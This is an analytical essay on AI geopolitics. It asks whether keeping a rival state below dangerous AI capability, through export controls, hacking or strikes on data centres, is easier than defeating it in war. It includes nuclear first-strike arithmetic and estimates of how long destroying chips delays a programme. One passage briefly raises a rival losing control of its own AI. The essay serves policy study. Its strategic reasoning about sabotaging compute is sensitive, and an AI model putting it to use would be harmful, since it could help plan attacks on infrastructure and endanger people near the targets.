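# Stopping a rival's dangerous AI and defeating the rival in war: are they different goals?

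## The two goals being compared

In artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, denial means keeping a rival state's AI programme below a dangerous level of capability for some period, whether through export controls, theft, hacking, bombs or other means. Defeat, a much older idea, means overcoming another state's armed forces or its will to go on fighting. Some strategists hold that a state can deny dangerous AI to a rival it could never defeat, even one with nuclear weapons, because disrupting the computation that produces an advanced AI model is a narrower task than winning a war.

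Denial succeeds if the rival's AI capability stays below some level L until some date T, while defeat succeeds if the rival can no longer fight or no longer wants to. The size of the denial task depends heavily on L and T. Delaying a single project by three months is a much smaller task than holding a whole country below the level of today's best models for a decade. To justify its choice of T, a state must expect to have something by then that makes the rival's AI less dangerous to it, such as better defences, a lead of its own or an agreement.

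The classic account of defeat comes from *On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He wrote that to overthrow an enemy, a state must reduce the enemy's military power until it cannot carry on the war. The state must also conquer the country, since the enemy could raise a new army there, and subdue the will of the government and its allies so that they sign a peace. But Clausewitz conceded that few wars go so far. Many end because one side comes to think that success is improbable or would require too great a sacrifice. "Defeat" can therefore range from the occupation of a country to a treaty signed by a tired government whose army is still in the field. Denial looks smallest when compared with total conquest, so a fair comparison also has to include more limited defeat, and whether the state could simply hurt the rival until it gave up the programme.

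Clausewitz also thought that a negative aim, meaning one of preventing something, is easier to achieve than a positive one, but that each act achieves less, so whoever pursues it must keep going for longer. He had in mind defenders who wear out an attacker, but an attacker who wants only to hold back a programme faces much the same trade-off.

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea into AI strategy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that rival powers would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for AI dominance, and that expecting sabotage would discourage such bids. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear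 standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. They believed MAIM already described the AI powers' situation. The sabotage could range from hacking to missiles, though they thought physical strikes on data centres were probably unnecessary.

### What a rival would be building

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. Software runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this process an enormous number of times. A frontier training run does this at the largest scale, with many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months to produce one of the most capable models in the world.

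The chips sit in a data centre, which connects, powers and cools them. Staff design the training run and keep it going when parts fail. They rely on algorithms, the methods by which the model learns, and on large stores of data. An attacker can find and break chips, buildings and power lines, but algorithms, data and finished weights are information, so a copy kept elsewhere survives the loss of any one building.

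Hendrycks and colleagues centre their strategy on compute, the computing power available for training and running AI. They write that leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, and that the compute used for a model correlates at over 95% with its scores on standard tests. But better algorithms can get the same result from less compute, so researchers speak of effective compute, which accounts for both. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips count as twice the effective compute.

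Strategists are alarmed by where such runs might lead. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it is automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from AI that merely assists human researchers. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, then 10,000 copies of it, which in theory would equal the labour of a million researchers. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, they reason, a decade of development would fit into a year. The tenfold figure is illustrative, but at that pace a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, because the leader might make years of progress before anyone caught up.

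Some expect such a lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A nuclear power's safety ordinarily depends on its second-strike force, the weapons it expects to have left after an enemy attacks first. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways advanced AI might remove that protection. It might find submarines in the open ocean, locate mobile missile launchers on land, or enable a missile defence good enough to stop the retaliation. They call this outcome a strategic monopoly and distinguish it from a lesser one, in which a state gains overwhelming cyberweapons or drones but its rivals' nuclear deterrents still work.

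All of this is conjecture about weapons that do not exist. But fear of a decisive advantage is enough to make a government consider sabotage, even if the forecast is wrong. In one outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues sketch, an American project keeps control of its recursion and gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Whether a government would be right to go ahead with sabotage depends heavily on whether the forecast is true.

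### Denial, deterrence, compellence and prevention

Arguments about stopping a rival's AI easily confuse ideas that strategists try to keep separate. Denial, for example, need not involve persuasion. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) treats it as a strategy in its own right, which aims to frustrate an adversary's military power. In the form closest to the AI case, which the paper calls capability elimination, the adversary never gets the means to use that power. One of its examples is the Allied sabotage of heavy-water plants to hold back the Nazi nuclear programme. The sabotage did not depend on persuading German leaders, but the Allies meant to defeat Germany anyway, so the case does not show that denial can replace defeat. Israel's practice of periodically destroying Hamas's weapons, known as "mowing the grass", comes closer to denial without victory, though Hamas is far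 weaker than a great power.

Deterrence tries to influence the rival's decision. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, so a government may decide not to pay for a training run if it expects saboteurs to ruin it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, so a government may hold back because it fears for its ports or its power grid. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for threats against targets unrelated to AI.

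Making a state stop something it is already doing is harder than deterring it from starting. The economist Thomas Schelling called the former compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A state that deters sets a red line, a threshold that would trigger a response if crossed, and waits, indefinitely if necessary. A state that compels must act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. It must set a deadline that allows time to comply, but not so much that compliance no longer matters. It must also credibly assure the other side that the pressure will end and that a second demand will not follow the first.

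Because AI programmes are already running, much of what this debate calls deterrence is compellence. Threatening a rival so that it does not begin a training run above a certain size is deterrence, while threatening it so that it halts a run already under way is compellence. In the second case, the run's finish date limits the time for bargaining. Assurance is also difficult, because a government that halts its programme has to believe that its rival will not use the pause to pull ahead, or demand its chips the following year.

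Schelling also distinguished brute force, by which a state takes or destroys what it is after, from coercion, which uses the prospect of pain to change a decision. He wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that brute force succeeds "when it is used", while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Professionals have confused these terms. *Coercion Theory* (2020) cites an unpublished draft of a US military manual that used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

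For AI, the distinction means that a threat of sabotage and an act of sabotage have to be justified separately. Someone defending the threat has to show that the rival will believe it, know what conduct would trigger it, and trust that restraint will keep it safe. If the threat works, nobody learns whether the sabotage would have worked. Someone defending the act has to show that it would set the programme back by a useful amount without unacceptable consequences for the state that carries it out. The act needs no warning, and a covert operation may well go better without one. The two justifications are connected, because if carrying out the threat would plainly be a disaster for the state that made it, the rival has good reason to doubt that the state will do it.

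Pre-emptive and preventive attacks differ in timing. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack it; Zilincik and Sweijs give Israel's opening of the Six-Day War in 1967 as a clear case. It attacks preventively to stop a threat it expects later, as the United States said it was doing when it invaded Iraq in 2003. International lawyers generally accept true pre-emption as self-defence but reject prevention.

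An attack on an unfinished training run is preventive by this standard, since the model does not yet exist and any hostile use of it is further off. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly used the term "preventive sabotage" in their paper. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME essay that launched the paper, instead used "preemptive sabotage" and said that destabilising projects would "provoke retaliation", a term that implies punishment. A defender of the looser wording could answer that if the finished model would settle the contest within weeks, its completion is the last chance to act, so waiting for an attack makes no sense. That answer holds only if the forecast of a decisive advantage is right and someone knows how close the run is to producing one.

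### Limited and general war

If denial involves open force, its advocates have to assume that the fighting can stay limited. Strategists have never agreed on what "limited" means. Robert Osgood, the best-known theorist of limited war, excused himself from the "terrible semantic bind" of defining it in *Concepts of General and Limited War* (1959), a lecture at the US Naval War College. Two years earlier he had defined it partly as war in which the combatants hold back from their utmost military effort. RealClearHistory's *Debunking Myths About and Defining 'Limited War'* (2022) objects that this leaves "effort" without a usable meaning. The encyclopedia article *Limited War* gives a firmer definition, in which the aims fall far short of subordinating the other state's will, the means fall far short of total resources, and the war ends in a bargain.

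To compare denial and defeat, it is enough to define a limited war as one in which both sides restrict their aims or their means, and a general war as one without such restriction. A state that destroys one data centre and then stops has limited its own conduct, but whether the war is limited also depends on how the rival responds.

### Three tests

The claim that a state can keep dangerous AI from a rival it cannot defeat in war must pass three tests, and failing any of them would be serious.

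Is denial technically a smaller task than defeating the rival in war? Answering this requires comparing what a state must find, reach and disable to keep an AI programme below the dangerous level with what it must overcome to beat the rival's forces or break its will. The answer may depend on the means used, since stealing weights, cutting off chips and bombing buildings require quite different abilities.

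Stopping a training run may not have a lasting effect, because the rival government still has most of its engineers and their knowledge and can start again. If it recovers before the date T, the attacker has to act again, against a rival that has learned from the first attack. A campaign that lasts years may take as many resources as the war it replaced.

An attacker chooses its own aims and weapons but not the rival's, so it cannot ensure that the contest stays limited. Clausewitz held that the value of the object determines how much a state will sacrifice for it. The strongest reason for attacking an AI programme is the belief that it will determine which state dominates. A rival that shares this belief will put the same value on keeping the programme and, by Clausewitz's principle, will sacrifice as much to keep it as the attacker will to stop it.

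## Why stopping a programme looks like the smaller task

The case for denial rests on three premises. To defeat a nuclear power, a state must take away almost all of its ability to retaliate, which no state has ever done. Stopping an AI programme only requires depriving it of something it cannot run without, and even partial damage helps. A state can also try to stop a programme now, even if its own AI is behind, while disarming a nuclear power would require much better AI than any that exists today. If all three premises hold, a state could deny its rival dangerous AI for years before it had any hope of defeating the rival, if it ever did.

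### What it takes to defeat a nuclear power

For most of history, a state had to beat an enemy's army before it could do much harm to the people behind it. Nuclear weapons changed that, because even a state that is losing on the battlefield can destroy its enemy's cities. The political scientist James Fearon takes this point from Schelling and builds on it in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the research organisation RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet is fairly safe from invasion because of its nuclear forces. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it to depose the Kim family or to make the regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

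The failure to make North Korea stop matters because the obvious alternative to sabotage and conquest is to hurt a rival until it gives up its AI programme. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A contest between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar point in a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over issues that matter enough to it. A government defending its AI programme could do the same.

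Smaller defeats are still possible. Fearon expects that whoever first makes good use of AI on the battlefield may be able to seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an overwhelming advantage that falls short of strategic monopoly. But a rival that has lost such territory still has its data centres and engineers. To end the rival's AI programme by defeating it, a state would have to occupy the country or dictate terms to its government, and either would require something close to a strategic monopoly.

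A state could protect itself from nuclear retaliation by destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or by shooting them down in flight. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, add a third way, cutting the communications through which leaders order a launch. This is hard to rely on alone. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

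### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads, and each has only a 1% chance of surviving an attacker's first strike. If each warhead's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%. On average, three survive. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of survival to about 1 in 5,800.

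Larger arsenals make this much worse for the attacker. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) estimate that China has about 350 deployed warheads and is on course for roughly 700 within a few years. They also cite a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The table gives the chance that no warhead survives for three arsenal sizes.

| Warheads | Each has a 1% chance of surviving | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
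|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 700 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 1,500 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 22% | 86% |

Real warheads do not survive independently of one another. A single submarine may carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy, and sinking it destroys them all. If 200 of the 300 warheads were on one submarine and the rest were scattered, the attacker would face 101 separate targets instead of 300, and its chance of complete success would rise to 36%. The average number of survivors would still be three, because on the rare occasions when the submarine escaped, all 200 of its warheads would survive. The attacker's mistakes may also be correlated, since a decoy that fools its sensors in one place will probably fool them elsewhere.

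Missile defence helps the attacker a great deal. Stopping nine out of ten surviving warheads would have the same effect as cutting each warhead's chance of survival from 1% to 0.1%. In the 300-warhead case, that raises the chance of escaping retaliation from 5% to 74%, which still leaves a 26% chance that at least one warhead gets through. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry about defences as well as weapons, writing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a state with a truly effective defence could strike first without having to destroy all of its rival's warheads. A leading power that expected others to build such defences might also feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage.

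A 1% chance of survival is plausible for missiles in fixed silos. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a summary of their article in *International Security*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, two warheads would leave a silo a 1% chance of surviving, if they failed independently. Lieber and Press concluded that plausible strikes could eliminate even a force of 200 silos.

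Silos are easier to target than mobile forces because they do not move. But Lieber and Press thought that mobile forces were getting easier to find too, as satellites, drones and ground sensors improved. They also noted that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They still believed that a state could deploy its weapons in ways that would survive an attack, and that the vulnerable countries were the weaker ones with small arsenals. On their account, North Korea's deterrent should be among the most fragile, yet Fearon uses it as his example of how much even a small arsenal protects. The two views are compatible if leaders hold back whenever they are unsure of success, however good the technical odds have become.

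### Whether AI could change the odds

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power in the ways Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because the other side could respond in many ways. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. They could also deploy more decoys and keep bombers in the air. Against a near-perfect missile shield, they could use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, which no missile shield would stop.

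Many of these measures need no advanced AI. Lalwani mentions hanging nets over roads and building dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy mentions driving the real launchers faster. Fearon points out that a commander can choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and a machine without detailed information about the toss cannot predict the result.

The attacker also cannot rehearse. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to confuse them, and Fearon does not see how an AI could give a trustworthy probability of success. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would simply accept it.

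Fearon does not claim to have covered every possibility. He uses the term "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, for the habit of crediting artificial general intelligence (AGI) with any power that physics allows. He concedes that his countermeasures would fail if AI could control generals' minds. He also accepts that AI might improve a first strike somewhat, and that the arms race to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. He is a specialist reasoning about weapons nobody has built, and he presents several of his conclusions as guesses. His argument is persuasive about how hard it would be for an attacker to be certain, but less so about timing, because a countermeasure only protects a state that adopts it before the attacker is ready. Winter-Levy and Lalwani likewise think that a very fast leap in AI could change their conclusions.

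*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) concentrates on that weakness. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker must do at once: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In his view, cost, not physics, has kept these out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But if AI took over most of the design and engineering, the leading state might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines.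 Pimpale thinks costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s.

His own figures give some reason to doubt a fall that large. In the accounts he examines from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by about half at one company and 70% at the other, which is a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require most of the spending on components, materials and factory work to disappear. Pimpale replies that components are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. His argument is plausible for small electronics made in low volumes, but it may not hold for the rest of a rocket.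 Even a threefold advantage would matter in an arms race, though it would not reverse a tenfold disadvantage.

For now, then, the premise that a state cannot defeat a well-armed nuclear rival looks sound. But it conflicts with the usual motive for denial, which is the fear that a rival with superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power. Fearon argues that a state with superintelligence still could not conquer a nuclear power, and concludes that a nuclear power therefore has much less reason to bomb anyone's data centres. If Pimpale is right, the fear is reasonable, but defeating a nuclear power is more achievable than the argument for denial assumes.

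An advocate of denial can reply that disarming a nuclear power is impossible today but may become possible once a rival has had years to turn superior AI into satellites and interceptors, so the time to act is before then. This is consistent, but it makes the case for denial depend on a forecast. Some motives for denial do not depend on that forecast. A state might fear that its rival will lose control of its AI, in which case nuclear deterrence is irrelevant. It might also be afraid without good reason. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review this dispute in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and note that even unfounded worries about a first strike might make states quick to act in a crisis.

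### What it takes to stop a training run

Disarming a country means destroying every warhead, because even one is dangerous. A frontier training run, by contrast, works only when chips, electricity, cooling, networks, software and staff are all available. Suppose a run has no spares for these six inputs, and an attacker has only a 30% chance of taking away each one. The chance of taking away at least one is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. These numbers are invented, like the 1% in the disarming example, but they illustrate the difference. An attacker that destroys each warhead with 99% reliability will probably fail to disarm a country with 300 of them, while a saboteur with a 30% chance against each input will probably halt the run.

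Partial success is also worth more to the saboteur. A country that loses half its nuclear weapons can still destroy its enemy's cities, but an AI project that loses half its chips and cannot replace them needs roughly twice as long to do the same computation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counts China's attacks on American AI as successful if they delay it by just six months or more. He thinks compute is currently so centralised that it is relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He estimates a chance of about 60% that China would attack and cause such a delay if it expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. This is one analyst's personal estimate, and most of his doubts are about whether China would dare to attack.

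The 88% figure assumes that the rival has only one site able to carry out the run. If it had five, an attacker with an 88% chance against each would have only a 53% chance of stopping them all. With ten sites the chance would be 29%, and with twenty about 8%. As the rival adds spare sites, stopping its AI becomes the same kind of problem as destroying its arsenal, where the attacker fails if it misses anything.

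Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China would each already have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and that neither could do so without nuclear weapons. This seems to contradict Delaney, but the two may have different tasks in mind. If only a few sites can host the largest runs, an attacker could halt those runs by disabling those sites. It might well have to hit hundreds to suppress everything else that a country's AI companies can do with smaller data centres. Which task a state faces depends on how capable an AI has to be before the state considers it dangerous. As algorithms improve and smaller sites can produce dangerous models, Mazarr's estimate becomes the relevant one.

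### Moving underground

A rival might also bury its data centres to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this unattractive because, they write, underground sites take three to five times as long to build and would push costs to several hundred billion dollars.

If these figures are right, a state that moves its data centres underground partly achieves its attacker's aim by slowing its own programme. But the figures are estimates, and when Hendrycks and colleagues published them, nobody had built a frontier-scale data centre deep underground to check them against. Burying one would probably be slow, because the builders must excavate the space, bring in huge amounts of electricity and carry out the heat, but it is hard to say whether it would take twice as long or five times as long.

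The nearest evidence concerns ordinary data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) includes a financial model in which the time a site takes to start operating matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay costs its illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is over 5% of its total value. Suppose a surface site takes two years to build. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take six to ten. If each extra year costs the same, the four to eight extra years would cost between a fifth and two-fifths of the site's value, not counting excavation. Companies therefore have a strong reason to stay above ground. But Carnegie modelled delays from slow permits and grid connections, so its result cannot confirm how long an underground site would take.

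Governments can accept losses that companies cannot. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Given such sums, a government could plausibly spend several hundred billion dollars to protect a programme that it thinks will decide which country dominates. Time is a more serious obstacle than money, but a state could go on training in its exposed data centres while it dug new ones. The slow construction would then set it back very little, unless an attacker destroyed the exposed sites first.

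A bunker protects against only some forms of denial. It does nothing about a chip shortage, for example, and little about a dishonest employee. The other main defence is to spread one run across many sites. Delaney mentions both this and hardened data centres, and says either would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might give China a chance to catch up.

How easy denial is therefore depends partly on what the target chooses to do. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure and to build in spare capacity, so that no single attack could disable it. Delaney points out that someone who favours mutual sabotage as a way of keeping the peace should want roughly the opposite, with data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and cybersecurity below the highest level. The premise that AI programmes are easy to stop is based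 on how companies have built them so far, which a government that took the threat seriously could change.

### How large a lead each goal needs

Forecasts of decisive AI advantage often start with a lead in AI and end with military victory, but much has to happen in between. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq, to show that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. He argues that superintelligence could quickly produce decades of such progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a study of competing expectations about the technology, quotes his view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the advantage would hold even against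 nuclear deterrents.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which limits how much the example proves. To turn a few months' lead in AI into a 30-year lead in weapons, a state would also have to design the weapons, build the factories, make the weapons in quantity and train forces to use them, all before the other side adapts. Fearon expects each of these steps to involve thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mazarr thinks superintelligence itself will arrive through many small advances, in some fields much earlier than in others, so no single moment would let one state impose its will on everyone.

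*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, illustrates the timescale with a hypothetical case, without predicting dates. In this case, AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines has not yet gone on its first deployment. This would alarm anyone who relies on submarines, but the advantage still comes ten years after the acceleration starts. It would be smaller if research into hiding submarines sped up as well.

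A state can attempt denial with tools that already exist, such as hackers, spies, export controls and missiles, and it can use them before the rival's programme has produced anything dangerous. It does not need to be ahead in AI, and a state that is ahead has less to gain from stopping the race. When Hendrycks and his co-authors presented their strategy in TIME, they imagined Beijing taking the lead and the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has little chance of competing in any other way.

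A government that believes it can easily halt a rival's training runs has to assume that the rival can halt its own, because being ahead in AI does not by itself protect a building or a power line. The leader therefore cannot count on keeping its lead long enough to turn it into victory. Hendrycks and colleagues welcome this, since MAIM depends on it, but it is a problem for a government that hopes to win the race while holding everyone else back. Such a government can harden and disperse its data centres, but this shows the rival how to do the same, and each side then finds it harder to halt the other's training runs.

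The opportunity to stop a rival's programme may not last. Mazarr argues that whoever reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent the attack. Pimpale likewise thinks that sabotage can help a lagging state only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AIs that matter. A nuclear arsenal might give the lagging state longer, but *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* holds that it only provides time to invest in a more resilient deterrent, and that a state without a comparable AI base will not make those improvements fast enough. Fearon and Winter-Levy are more hopeful, because many of the available countermeasures are simple. If they are right, a lagging state has time to improve its deterrent. Otherwise, it faces a deadline that it cannot see clearly, and the ease of stopping the rival's programme tempts it to strike before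 it knows that it must.

### A single success and a sustained one

The comparison so far, between one disarming strike and one act of sabotage, makes stopping a programme look easier than it is. Sabotage can succeed with much less damage, but the rival starts rebuilding immediately. A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, though if it works, the attacker can dictate terms, which could include an end to the rival's AI programme.

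Suppose a state wants to keep its rival below a dangerous level for five years, and each successful attack delays the rival by six months, the delay Delaney uses as his standard. The state needs ten successes in a row, because the rival only has to complete one run. If each attack has an 88% chance of success, the chance of ten successes is about 28%. At 95%, it is about 60%. If each attack delayed the rival by two and a half years instead, the state would need only two successes, and at 88% its chance would be 77%. These figures assume that the attacks never get harder, although the rival would surely disperse its chips and improve its security after the first one.

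Denial still has one large advantage, which is that a failed attempt risks less. An attacker whose disarming strike fails may lose its cities, but one whose sabotage fails may get another chance after the rival finishes a training run, provided the rival does not treat the sabotage as an act of war. A state can therefore attempt denial at odds that no sane government would accept for a nuclear first strike. Whether a campaign of denial is a smaller task than defeating the rival depends mostly on how many attacks it takes, and therefore on how long each attack delays the programme.

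## How much delay the destruction of computing power buys

How long an attack on a rival's chips delays its AI programme depends heavily on how quickly new chips arrive, and they now arrive very quickly. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in computing capacity over the past year at 2.6-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped processors equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for such counts. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million. Destroying it would remove less computing power than Broadcom alone shipped in that quarter.

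### Replacing the lost chips

Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute today and expects to have 2.5 in a year. An attack destroys 90% of the stock, leaving 0.1. If the stock has been growing at the same pace for some time, the country last had so little about two and a half years ago, so the attack initially sets it back by that much. But if the 1.5 units it expected to add still arrive, the country has 1.6 a year later. Without the attack it would have reached 1.6 after about six months, so it is now only six months behind schedule. If additions continue as planned, it is two months behind after two years.

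If the stock multiplies by g each year and an attack destroys a fraction f of it, the stock after t years is g^t − f. The country is then −ln(1 − f/g^t) / ln g years behind schedule. This delay shrinks over time because f stays fixed while g^t grows. The table uses g = 2.5.

| Share of the stock destroyed | Behind schedule on the day | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
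| 90% | 30 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 99% | 60 months | 7 months | 2 months |

If the attacker strikes only once, destroying 99% of the rival's chips instead of 90% doubles the setback on the first day, but a year later the rival is less than a month further behind. The rival still loses some work permanently, because in the first year after a 90% loss it can do only about 45% of the computation it had planned.

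These results depend on the new chips arriving on time and on having data centres to house them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the buildings for next year's chips are mostly under construction already, and an attacker could hit those too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay a data centre by years. If all the planned deliveries slipped by a year, then after two years the country in the example would be 18 months behind instead of two months.

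An attack would also cause a longer delay if computing power were growing more slowly. Sales of computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs, though not statistically significant ones, that growth is still slowing. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, a country that lost 90% of it would still be more than two years behind a year later.

### How better algorithms shorten the delay

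Counting chips alone overstates the setback, because a rival needs fewer chips each year to reach the same result. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says algorithmic efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years. A country that lost 90% of its chips and never replaced any could train the same model it can train today after about 25 months.

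If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Losing 90% of the chips then sets progress back 14 months on the day of the attack, instead of the 30 months calculated from chip growth alone. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years.

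But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so an attack would also slow algorithmic improvement, and 14 months is probably too low an estimate of the delay for a country that has to make its own discoveries. A country that can copy other people's should recover faster. The same blog post puts U.S. compute at ten times China's, yet Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between their best models at only two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. A tenfold shortage of chips seems to delay a follower much less than it would delay the leader.

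Denial gets harder over time because the compute needed to reach the dangerous level L keeps falling, even if nobody builds another data centre. If it falls threefold a year, an attacker that wants to hold a country below L for ten years would have to keep that country's compute below a limit that shrinks almost 60,000-fold. The decline may well slow before then, but even a much slower one would eventually bring L within reach of small sites that are hard to find.

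### What an attack leaves behind

The knowledge behind a destroyed training run mostly survives. Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium is scarce and states can withhold it. AI methods are similarly useless without chips, but companies sell chips all over the world. The methods spread through open publication, often within weeks or months. Leading companies keep some of their newest work secret, which slows their competitors, but a company's own engineers would still know those secrets after an attack on its buildings.

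A country also would not necessarily need foreigners to rebuild. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. According to Dotterrer, nearly all of its roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

Even an unfinished training run can survive an attack, because developers save copies of the model at intervals and can resume elsewhere from the last one. Anyone can already download the weights of many finished models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months by October. If closed models passed the dangerous level L a year ago, no attack on data centres can keep a rival below it.

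To keep a rival from getting a more advanced model, the attacker has to act before training finishes. After that, destroying chips can only limit how widely the rival uses the model, which still has some value. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at work. A country that could run that many would be able to run only 1,000 if it lost nine-tenths of its chips.

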